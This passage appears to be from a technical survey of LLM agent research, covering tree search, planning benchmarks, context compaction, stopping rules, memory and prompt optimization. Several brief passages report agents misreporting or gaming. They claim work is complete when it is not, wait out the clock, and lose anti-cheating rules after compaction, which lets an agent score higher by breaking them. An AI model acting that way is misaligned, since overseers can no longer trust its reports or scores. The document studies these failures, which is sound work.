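Tree search compares several courses of action before settling on one. It takes the current state and some candidate actions, explores what follows from each, and returns the most promising path. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) applied this to written reasoning. A model proposed several next steps, scored them, continued from the best and went back if they led nowhere. *Language Agent Tree Search*, or LATS, from the same year, extended the method to actions with observable results. To decide which state $s$ to explore next, it picks the one with the highest value of

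$$V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(s)}}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the state, based on the model's judgment and the results so far, and $N$ is the number of visits. The second term is large for states that the search has rarely visited, and $w$ sets the weight of this term.

The search needs a good way to score unfinished work. Three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 paths, so the agent has to abandon most of them early without discarding the right one. It must also be able to return to an earlier state. It can restore the old files after editing code, but it may not be able to recover the money after paying out a refund. Xu and colleagues add that text from failed branches can confuse the model later, so some systems keep each branch in a separate context.

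### Predicting the result of an action

An agent may be able to simulate an action that it can't undo before taking it. A world model takes a state and a proposed action and predicts the next state, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The agent can compare the predictions for several actions and take only the action with the best predicted result. ARTIS, another system in the survey by Xu and colleagues, uses an internal simulator in this way before high-risk actions.

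The predictions have to be accurate in the situations the agent meets, and their errors accumulate. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, a ten-step forecast is right only about 60% of the time. An agent can limit this accumulation by taking one action, observing the result and making a new forecast from there.

A language model can serve as its own world model, and *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well this works. The study gave open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. Larger models and longer reasoning gave better answers about whether an action was possible and what it would change. They helped much less with questions about whether a goal could be reached at all, or which facts any successful plan would have to make true along the way.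 The models could often predict the result of one step but struggled to consider the range of possible plans.

The researchers also had the models search more systematically, using files that listed the states still to explore, the states already visited and the dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use this set-up, systematic search was no more accurate overall than ordinary written reasoning. Keeping records of a search does not help much if the model misjudges which branches can reach the goal.

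### Checking plans with other software

Planning programs are much older than language models. They usually work from a description in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists the facts at the start, the facts required at the end and the available actions. Each action has conditions and effects. For example, driving a truck from Paris to London requires the truck to be in Paris and a route to connect the two cities. Afterwards, the truck is in London and no longer in Paris. A program can use this description to check any plan by applying its actions one at a time.

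*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining such checkers with a language model. The model uses its general knowledge and ideas to suggest a complete plan. If the checkers find a fault, the model receives their criticism and tries again. The system returns only a plan that passes, which guarantees that the plan is valid. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) mentions another arrangement, in which the model only translates the problem into PDDL and a planning program solves it.

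Both arrangements require a formal description of everything that matters. Like the specification for a proof checker, this description can leave something out, such as the fact that trucks need fuel. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in limited settings such as customer service, but not the 50 to 500 or more actions of open-ended work such as software engineering. Open-endedness is probably a bigger obstacle than length, because a checker can step through a very long plan quickly if the formal description covers every action.

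A system could also give easy problems to the model and hard ones to a planning program. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that an old heuristic predicts difficulty well. It estimates the length of a plan by pretending that actions never make any fact false, so the truck would be in Paris and London at once. Its ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with their true shortest plan lengths. But plan length alone doesn't determine whether a given model will succeed, so the system also needs data on that model's failures.

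### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes voting on single steps to an extreme. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

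MAKER makes separate model calls for each move. A call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The software keeps collecting answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, all $s$ steps succeed with probability

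$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and 20 disks, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, and made every move correctly.

The method depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about 0.004% of answers would be fully correct, and votes would almost never match. That version would cost well over 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves, according to the researchers' formula.

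Errors in different votes must also be independent. In a trial with 10,000 moves, two runs of GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong. In the full run, however, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such shared errors, MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. As with a vote over whole answers, these methods cannot correct a step that the model usually gets wrong.

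The short contexts may explain why voting worked much better here than in the running-total task. Each call included only the current position, with no record of earlier mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that the number of steps in a task and the amount of text a model must read at once can vary independently.

MAKER needs a task that can be divided into small steps, each with an answer that software can compare between votes. The researchers also supplied the strategy in this experiment, so the result shows that models can carry out a very long plan, but not that they can devise one. Meyerson and colleagues also tested a version in which models choose how to divide the task, and they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

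### Can language models plan?

Much of the evidence that language models could not plan came from PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark from Kambhampati's research group. In Blocksworld, a typical PlanBench task, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Early models did badly even with five blocks or fewer, and failed almost completely when researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones. A model that worked out the consequences of each action should not have needed familiar names, so sceptics concluded that models were mostly recalling similar plans. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people also reason better about familiar things.

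*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method did not help.

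In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. The models had to list every move, and some stopped early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate, though there were only a few trials. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple had counted those cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised the same objection.

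Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles in a revised version of their paper, but kept their conclusion. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the model typically made its first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before it could have reached its token limit. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

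Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, but writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of planning because it is a textbook exercise. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then made mistakes carrying it out. This explains the Hanoi results fairly well, because an error rate below 2% per move can produce a first mistake around move 40. It does not explain the failures on an 11-move crossing, which remain the better evidence of weak planning in those models.

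Newer models have largely settled the question. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used 360 new problems from eight areas, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The classical planners each had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each solved with the original names and with random ones:

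| Model or planner | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best classical planner. Its reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random names, so memory may have helped there. But on the four kinds it never recognized, it lost only seven problems in total. It solved all 45 problems in one area but only 16 in another, where LAMA solved 34. It also needed far more computation than the planners, and unlike some of them, it cannot guarantee a shortest plan.

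Some models still plan worse when the names in a problem are unfamiliar. Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the terms in Blocksworld problems without changing the problems themselves, and the tested model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model attempted every problem but wrote more malformed or impossible actions as the names became less familiar.

### Plans with many constraints

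Formal puzzles give the planner every relevant fact, while an agent planning a trip has to look up opening hours, prices and tickets. Agents score lower on recent benchmarks that require this kind of research, although none of the results below include models as new as GPT-6.2 Astra.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on planning multi-day trips and filling shopping carts within a budget. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, got 54.2% of the shopping carts and 35.0% of the travel plans completely right. Without reasoning, it got 0.4% of the travel plans right.

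In the travel tasks, errors add up across requirements as well as steps. GPT-5.2 passed an average of 88.5% of the eight general checks, such as timing and cost, and met all of the traveller's own wishes in 83.3% of cases. If these results were independent, about $0.885^8 \times 0.833$, or 31%, of plans would pass everything, close to the actual 35.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 11%, but 22.7% of its plans were fully correct, so its errors must have clustered in the same plans.

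Agents often failed to look up information they needed, or missed a constraint the user had not mentioned, such as an attraction being closed that day. They were also poor at checking the whole plan and going back to change an earlier choice. Moving one museum visit to another day can affect the hotel, the train and the budget, so fixing a single fault may mean redoing much of the plan.

Carrying out long computer tasks is harder still. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), runs averaged 239 rounds and 89 minutes. The best of the 17 models, Grok 4.5, completed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average across models was 6.4%. Many agents made partial progress but ran out of time, and others stopped without properly checking whether they had finished.

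## Managing context, budget and stopping in long runs

An agent that works for several hours can produce more text than its context window can hold. The scaffold then has to remove some of that text, and the agent may fail if it needed what was removed. The agent or the scaffold must also decide when to stop, and agents often stop when they could still improve the result.

### Performance in long histories

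Accuracy tends to fall well before the context window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) cites losses of 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew longer, even though the inputs still contained all the relevant information.

Models show a similar loss in conversations. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated users who left details out of their first request and supplied them later. The 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received complete instructions at once. They also became much less reliable and usually did not recover after a wrong turn. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than lose ability. The 39% figure is a poor guide to the many agents that receive the whole task at the start. The drop in General AgentBench scores on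 longer runs is closer evidence for them.

### Replacing the history with a summary

Compaction usually starts when the context window is 90% to 95% full. The scaffold prompts the model to summarize its work, then opens a new context containing the summary, and the agent continues from there. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens. At the next compaction, the model summarizes the old summary together with everything since, as *RECAP* (2026) describes. A detail that one summary omits is missing from all later ones unless the agent finds it again.

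In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent still succeeds after its history is compressed, using 200 tasks it had solved three times out of three. They interrupted a successful run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the original run had taken from that point. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarizing models, and 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. The action limit probably explains part of the drop, because a run that needed one extra step counted as a failure.

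The point of interruption had opposite effects on search and coding. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| What the agent continued from | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, with summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding, with summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Coding, edited files but no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

A coding agent can reread the files it has edited, which largely contain its progress, whereas a search agent's evidence exists only in its context, so a late summary of a search run has more to preserve. In coding, the early summaries did not help, while later ones added about 14 points, presumably because by then the agent had made decisions and failed attempts that were not visible in the code.

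Agents often repeated work until they ran out of actions when a summary omitted progress, and they tended to stop too early when it presented a tentative finding as settled. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a related problem in which an agent, after compaction, cannot distinguish plans the summarizing model invented from facts that tools returned. Most of the 29 compaction prompts it surveyed ask for decisions and next steps, which invites such plans. The paper proposes checking each summary entry against the tool results and deleting entries that contain only plans or interpretations.

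### What agents can recover from files

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues found much less harm from compaction in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). Their agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small models, in runs that often took several hundred thousand tokens. Forcing compaction at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 then compacted its context at least 15 times per run. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on paper reproduction at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. They used only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so they could have missed small effects.

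No other method tested beat a plain summary by the same model. One method saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the agent its location. This did not help the two newer models, even though it should make compaction lossless, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score dropped to about 0.24. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt Claude Opus 4.6. Deleting old tool results while keeping a record of the calls worked about as well as the plain summary.

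The two studies are consistent if agents recover lost information mainly by rereading their own files. Salle and colleagues gave agents time to do this, while Chen and colleagues allowed no extra actions and included search tasks with little to reread.

Instructions are harder to recover. Three rules against cheating in the program-building task, such as not using the internet, appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, and about two were missing by the tenth compaction. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A test score would not reveal this loss, since an agent that has forgotten a rule may score higher by breaking it. Scaffolds can avoid the problem by copying the user's instructions word for word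 into each new context.

### Folding a finished subtask

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose what to compress. The agent has two extra tools. It calls `branch` to start a subtask in a temporary context and `return` to end it with a short message. The scaffold then removes the steps in between and keeps only the message. In the shop example, the agent could open a branch to look for copies of the shipping condition, read thirty files there, and return one sentence naming `shipping.py` and `invoice.py`.

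If $\tau_{<i}$ is the full history before step $i$ and $\mathcal{F}$ removes the steps inside finished branches, the agent chooses its next action from

$$\pi_\theta\big(a_i \mid q, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{<i})\big),$$

where $q$ is the task. An ordinary agent uses $\tau_{<i}$ itself. Folding compresses work when a subtask is complete, whereas ordinary compaction can interrupt the agent in the middle of one. In one search, four branches reduced 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

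The researchers trained a model with 36 billion weights to work in each of these ways, using reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on the first attempt:

| Method | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus (search) | SWE-bench Verified (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32K | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| Full history | 327K | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summaries | 32K | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding, same training | 32K | 56.7 | 56.4 |
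| Folding, special training | 32K | 62.0 | 58.0 |

The special training penalized the model for doing long work outside a branch and for straying from the subtask inside a branch. Much of folding's advantage comes from this training. With the same training as the other methods, folding beat summaries by 4.0 points on search (six of the 150 questions) and by 1.4 points on coding. Before any training, the folding agent scored 42.0% on search, compared with 47.8% for an agent with the full 327K history.

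Sub-agents also keep long work out of the main context. The main agent sends a request and gets back only the result. A branch starts with everything in the main thread, but a sub-agent with a fresh context has only what the request contains, so it may break a rule that the main agent left out. Sub-agents can work in parallel, which saves time when the parts are independent. Sun and colleagues also tried parallel branches on the search questions. The agent read 110 pages instead of 80 but scored 61.3%, about the same as with one branch at a time. With both branches and sub-agents, the main agent gets a conclusion without the evidence behind it and may have to repeat the work to check it.

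Training a model to write better summaries is hard because the reward comes at the end of the run and depends on many later actions. *Mosaic* (2026) therefore estimates the value of each summary separately. It compares the probability the model assigns to the correct answer when given the full history with the probability it assigns when given the summary instead.

### Agents that stop early

A run can also end too soon even with plenty of context left. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, using 665 runs on AutoLab, which has 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and 1,517 runs on FrontierSWE, which has 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Both benchmarks grade intermediate submissions and keep the best score. For most of the FrontierSWE analysis, they used only the 724 runs with complete grade records.

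On AutoLab, the agent ended 66% of runs itself, typically after about a third of the available time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the time limit, typically about halfway through. FrontierSWE does not record why, but in nearly all of these runs the agent had just submitted work. An agent's last submission was a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for earlier submissions. Agents therefore seem to stop because they have submitted something, whether or not it was an improvement.

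Most AutoLab agents that stopped said the work was complete. About 11% of the stops were probably unintended. In some of these, the model announced its next step but made no tool call, which ends the loop.

Zheng and colleagues compared each run that ended early with other runs by the same model on the same task that had similar scores and were still working. By the deadline, the comparison runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

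### Stalls and headroom

An obvious rule is to stop a run that has not improved for a while. Zheng and colleagues compared this signal with headroom, the distance between a run's best score $B$ and a reference level $R$ based on what other runs reach:

$$g = R - B.$$

Comparing runs by the same model on the same task after the same amount of time holds difficulty and ability constant. In these comparisons, a stall predicted a longer wait for the next improvement. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement multiplied the odds of a new best in the next step by 0.92 on AutoLab, which could be chance, and by 0.74 on FrontierSWE. A stall did not predict a smaller improvement, but more headroom predicted a larger one. When a run was 10 points behind the runs it was compared with, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 on FrontierSWE.

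In the paper's example, two runs of the same GLM model on one AutoLab task had used 35% of their time, and neither had improved for about 10% of it. A stopping rule based on stalls would have treated them alike, but the run with a best score of 65 gained another 22.7 points before it ended, while the run with a best score of 91 gained 1.0.

Suppose $\pi(x)$ is the chance of an improvement in the next step after a stall of length $x$, $\mu(g)$ is its expected size, and $c$ is the cost of a step in points. Continuing is worthwhile if

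$$\pi(x)\,\mu(g) > c.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that another step has a 10% chance of improving either run, and that its cost is equivalent to 0.5 points. If an improvement would add an average of 15 points to the run at 65 points, the expected gain is 1.5 points and the run should continue. If it would add an average of 1 point to the run at 91, the expected gain is 0.1 points and the run should stop. Even if the run at 91 had just improved and its chance were 20%, the expected gain would be only 0.2 points. The run at 65 should continue unless its chance falls below about 3%.

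Between these clear cases, a stall can change the decision. A step may be worth taking even if its expected gain alone doesn't quite justify the resources it uses, because a new best result would end the stall and make further improvements more likely. Zheng and colleagues estimate that taking the stall into account left the decision unchanged in 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

The rule applies to each run separately. Someone who already had the 91-point result and needed only one good answer would gain nothing from the other run, which ended at about 88.

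### Replaying stopping rules

The researchers tested several rules by replaying the recorded runs. To simulate stopping a run, they cut off its record, and to simulate a restart, they switched to another recorded run by the same model on the same task. The table gives the change in score:

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart when the agent quits | One run, same time limit | +4.4 | +3.5 |
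| Restart when the agent quits | Two shorter runs, same working time | +0.8 | +9.6 |
| Also restart after a stall | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Stop when headroom is low | Best simple rule, same working time | +5.9 | +5.4 |

Restarting when the agent quits helps mainly because it uses time that would otherwise be unused. Restarting when progress stalls did no better than tuned baselines with the same working time, because it discards the progress of runs that may still have much to gain. Any restart rule must also keep the best submission so far, since returning the last attempt's final result instead scored about 8 points below a single run.

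The headroom rule in the last row sets $R$ so that a quarter of other models' final scores on the task lie above it. It uses those models' runs to estimate how much a run with similar headroom gains in the next 10% of the time. It stops when that gain is too small to justify the time, and restarts when the agent quits. When the researchers chose the rule's settings on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, the gains were similar, at 6.3 and 5.5 points. The same procedure gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points when it used stalls instead of headroom.

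These rules need scores during the run, which an agent repairing software against hidden tests does not have. Headroom also needs other runs for comparison, which a new task lacks. Using the maximum possible score as the reference still gained 2.4 points on AutoLab, but FrontierSWE scores are too far below the maximum for this to work. The replays also assume that an agent works the same way when it has less time, and they cannot test the effect of a scaffold that prompts the agent to keep going. Zheng and colleagues cite three selected runs from another benchmark in which such prompting raised scores by 7% to 25%.

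Early stopping also affects comparisons between models. On AutoLab, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranked sixth and seventh of seven models by progress per hour allowed, but first and second by progress per hour worked.

### Whether agents use extra time well

An agent that keeps working may still achieve little. Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, compared long runs with repeated sampling. If all attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, the best of $k_a$ attempts beats the best of $k_b$ with probability

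$$\frac{k_a}{k_a+k_b}.$$

Plotted against the logarithm of computation, independent attempts give a straight line on the Elo scale, which chess uses to turn win rates into ratings. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts should rise above that line. On a two-week programming contest from 2022, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 improved quickly at first, but after 24 hours their progress had flattened and they had fallen below the line. The best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. This was a single contest with five runs per agent. *When Agents Slow Down*, a later paper from the same group (Zheng and colleagues), also found that long sessions eventually gain less than independent attempts.

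Agents may put less thought into each step as a run goes on. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) found that five models wrote less per response as improvements became harder to find, and it proposes alternating between fresh sessions. More reasoning can keep a run productive. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a model designing circuits solved another 10% of the tasks between the second and sixth hours at its highest reasoning setting, but no more at the low, medium and high settings. At the lowest setting, in every run that had not succeeded after six hours, the model had stopped changing the circuit within the first hour.

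### Estimating time and cost

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to work for a set time on 222 tasks, with requested times from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long. Swapping the scaffolds had little effect, so the differences come mainly from the models.

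An agent can finish on time without making good use of the time. Of 158 Astra runs with usable records, the agent just waited for the time to run out in 14 and rechecked earlier work in 74. The longest requested time improved the score over the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks.

Agents were worse at predicting how long they would need. Their forecasts were mostly too high and typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports forecasts 5 to 10 times too high for agentic tasks. After a run, agents could estimate its length quite accurately from timestamps. Without such clues, Sol's typical error grew from 7% to a factor of more than five.

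With budgets such as tokens and money, models err in the opposite direction. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own run up to a given step and asked how much more of the budget it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. All five underestimated the remaining amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

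Their warnings are still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small model's accuracy at recognizing impossible tasks in a box-pushing puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the cost was harder. Even after training, the model's predicted ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

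## Carrying lessons from one task to the next

If an agent's weights stay fixed, a lesson from one task can reach the next only as text that the scaffold puts into a later context, either from a memory or as part of the prompt. For a new task $x$, the scaffold selects some entries $M(x)$ from the memory $M$ and adds them to the input, so the agent's output is

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)]).$$

The weights $\theta$ never change, so everything the agent has learned is in $M$. Reflexion used such a memory for repeated attempts at one task, but a memory can also help with tasks the agent has never seen.

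### How a failed search becomes a lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a simple version of the whole cycle for agents that use websites and repair software. In one of their examples, an agent on a shopping site typed an imprecise search query, got back a long list that included irrelevant products, and failed. The run then goes through these steps:

1. The model that did the task reads the trajectory and labels it a success or a failure, without an answer key.
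2. The model works out why the run succeeded or failed and writes up to three lessons. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice that name no particular website or query. Here the advice was to write better search queries and use the site's filters.
3. The scaffold stores the lessons with the task and the trajectory. It also converts the task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
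4. When a new task arrives, the scaffold finds the stored task with the most similar embedding and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions. At each step, the agent has to say whether it wants to use each lesson.

There is no step for deletion, so ReasoningBank keeps every lesson, including wrong ones.

A stored lesson can save an agent many steps. An agent without memory took 29 steps to buy well-reviewed men's shoes at the lowest price because it could not find the right filter. An agent with a stored lesson about filtering the products first took 10 steps.

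Retrieving more lessons does not always help. On shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from the most similar past task, and 44.4% with lessons from four past tasks. The rate may have been lower with four because some of the lessons conflicted or did not apply.

### What to keep from a trajectory

The simplest memory stores whole trajectories and shows the agent similar ones as examples. An older method called Synapse does this. Another, Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), extracts routines from successful runs, such as the usual steps for finding an order. ReasoningBank stores more general strategies. Ouyang and colleagues gave all three the same storage and retrieval, so the comparison isolates what the agent keeps. These are the percentages of 684 web tasks completed:

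| What the agent stores | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Routines (AWM) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Strategies (ReasoningBank) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

Strategies can also draw on failures. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successful runs only and 49.7% when it added lessons from failed runs. AWM's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when its memory included failed runs, presumably because an agent that copies a routine from a failed run repeats the failure.

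### Editing a playbook item by item

Instead of retrieving separate lessons, an agent can keep one growing document and read all of it before each task. If a model rewrites the document after every task, a single rewrite can delete most of its content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening to an earlier method on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve email, files and other everyday applications. After 60 updates, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no document.

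Their method, ACE, keeps a playbook of short items and never rewrites the whole document. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. After a task, one model call draws lessons from the trajectory and another turns them into a few new or changed items. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. If the playbook grows too long, ACE merges or removes old and little-used items.

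With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while filling the context with worked examples raised it only to 46.0%. On the easier half of the benchmark, ACE gained 17.0 points with item-by-item edits and 3.6 points without them, so most of the benefit came from preserving detail.

Longer notes use more input tokens. The playbook roughly doubled them, from 172,000 to 366,000 per task, although caching offsets much of the cost. Zhang and colleagues point out that some tasks need little detail. For example, agents often answer questions that combine facts from several articles better with short general instructions.

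### Keeping critiques in files

Revision methods such as Self-Refine generate a new critique for every task, even when it repeats the last one. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) lets the agent save what it learned from a critique in ordinary text files. Before a task, the agent lists the file names and opens those that look relevant. After receiving feedback, it writes a new file or edits an old one, so it can correct advice that turned out to be wrong. The agent is prompted to record general principles instead of details of one assignment.

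Gallego tested this on writing tasks that a model judge scored against rubrics the agent could not see. After two rounds of feedback, three models matched or beat a method that critiques and revises every draft. In a sequence of 12 mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with memory and feedback and 0.52 without either. This shows that keeping feedback is useful, but not that files are better than other kinds of memory. The test also covered few tasks, and because the feedback and the scores came from the same rubrics, the agent may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. Choosing files by name may become difficult with thousands of them.

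### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can also use lessons to improve the agent's standing instructions before deployment. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this for systems that make one or more model calls, each with its own prompt. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and repeats four steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool of candidates and runs the system on a few training tasks.
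2. A model reads the trajectories, the scores and any feedback in words, such as compiler errors. It works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
3. GEPA runs the same tasks with the new prompt. If the score has not improved, it discards the prompt.
4. If the score has improved, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on a separate set of selection tasks.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection tasks. In one system that searches for facts twice, the original prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query. GEPA replaced it with instructions to find what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search returned the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the second query should be about the region.

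Always revising the best prompt tends to get stuck after an early improvement. GEPA therefore keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one selection task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on some. It then picks prompt $k$ with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j},$$

where $f_k$ is the number of tasks on which prompt $k$ has the top score. A prompt with a mediocre average can survive if it solves a task that the others fail. Across four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the original prompts, twice the 6.1 points gained by always revising the best one.

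Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and GRPO had 24,000 runs per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Runs allowed for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
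| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average, with about a sixth of the runs. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GRPO scored clearly higher on AIME, perhaps because competition mathematics depends more on skill than on knowing what the task requires.

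The comparison favours GEPA in two ways. GEPA gets written feedback while GRPO gets only a score, and 24,000 runs is few for reinforcement learning, which sometimes uses hundreds of thousands. The result is good evidence that rewriting prompts works better when runs are scarce, but it doesn't show how well GRPO would do with more training.

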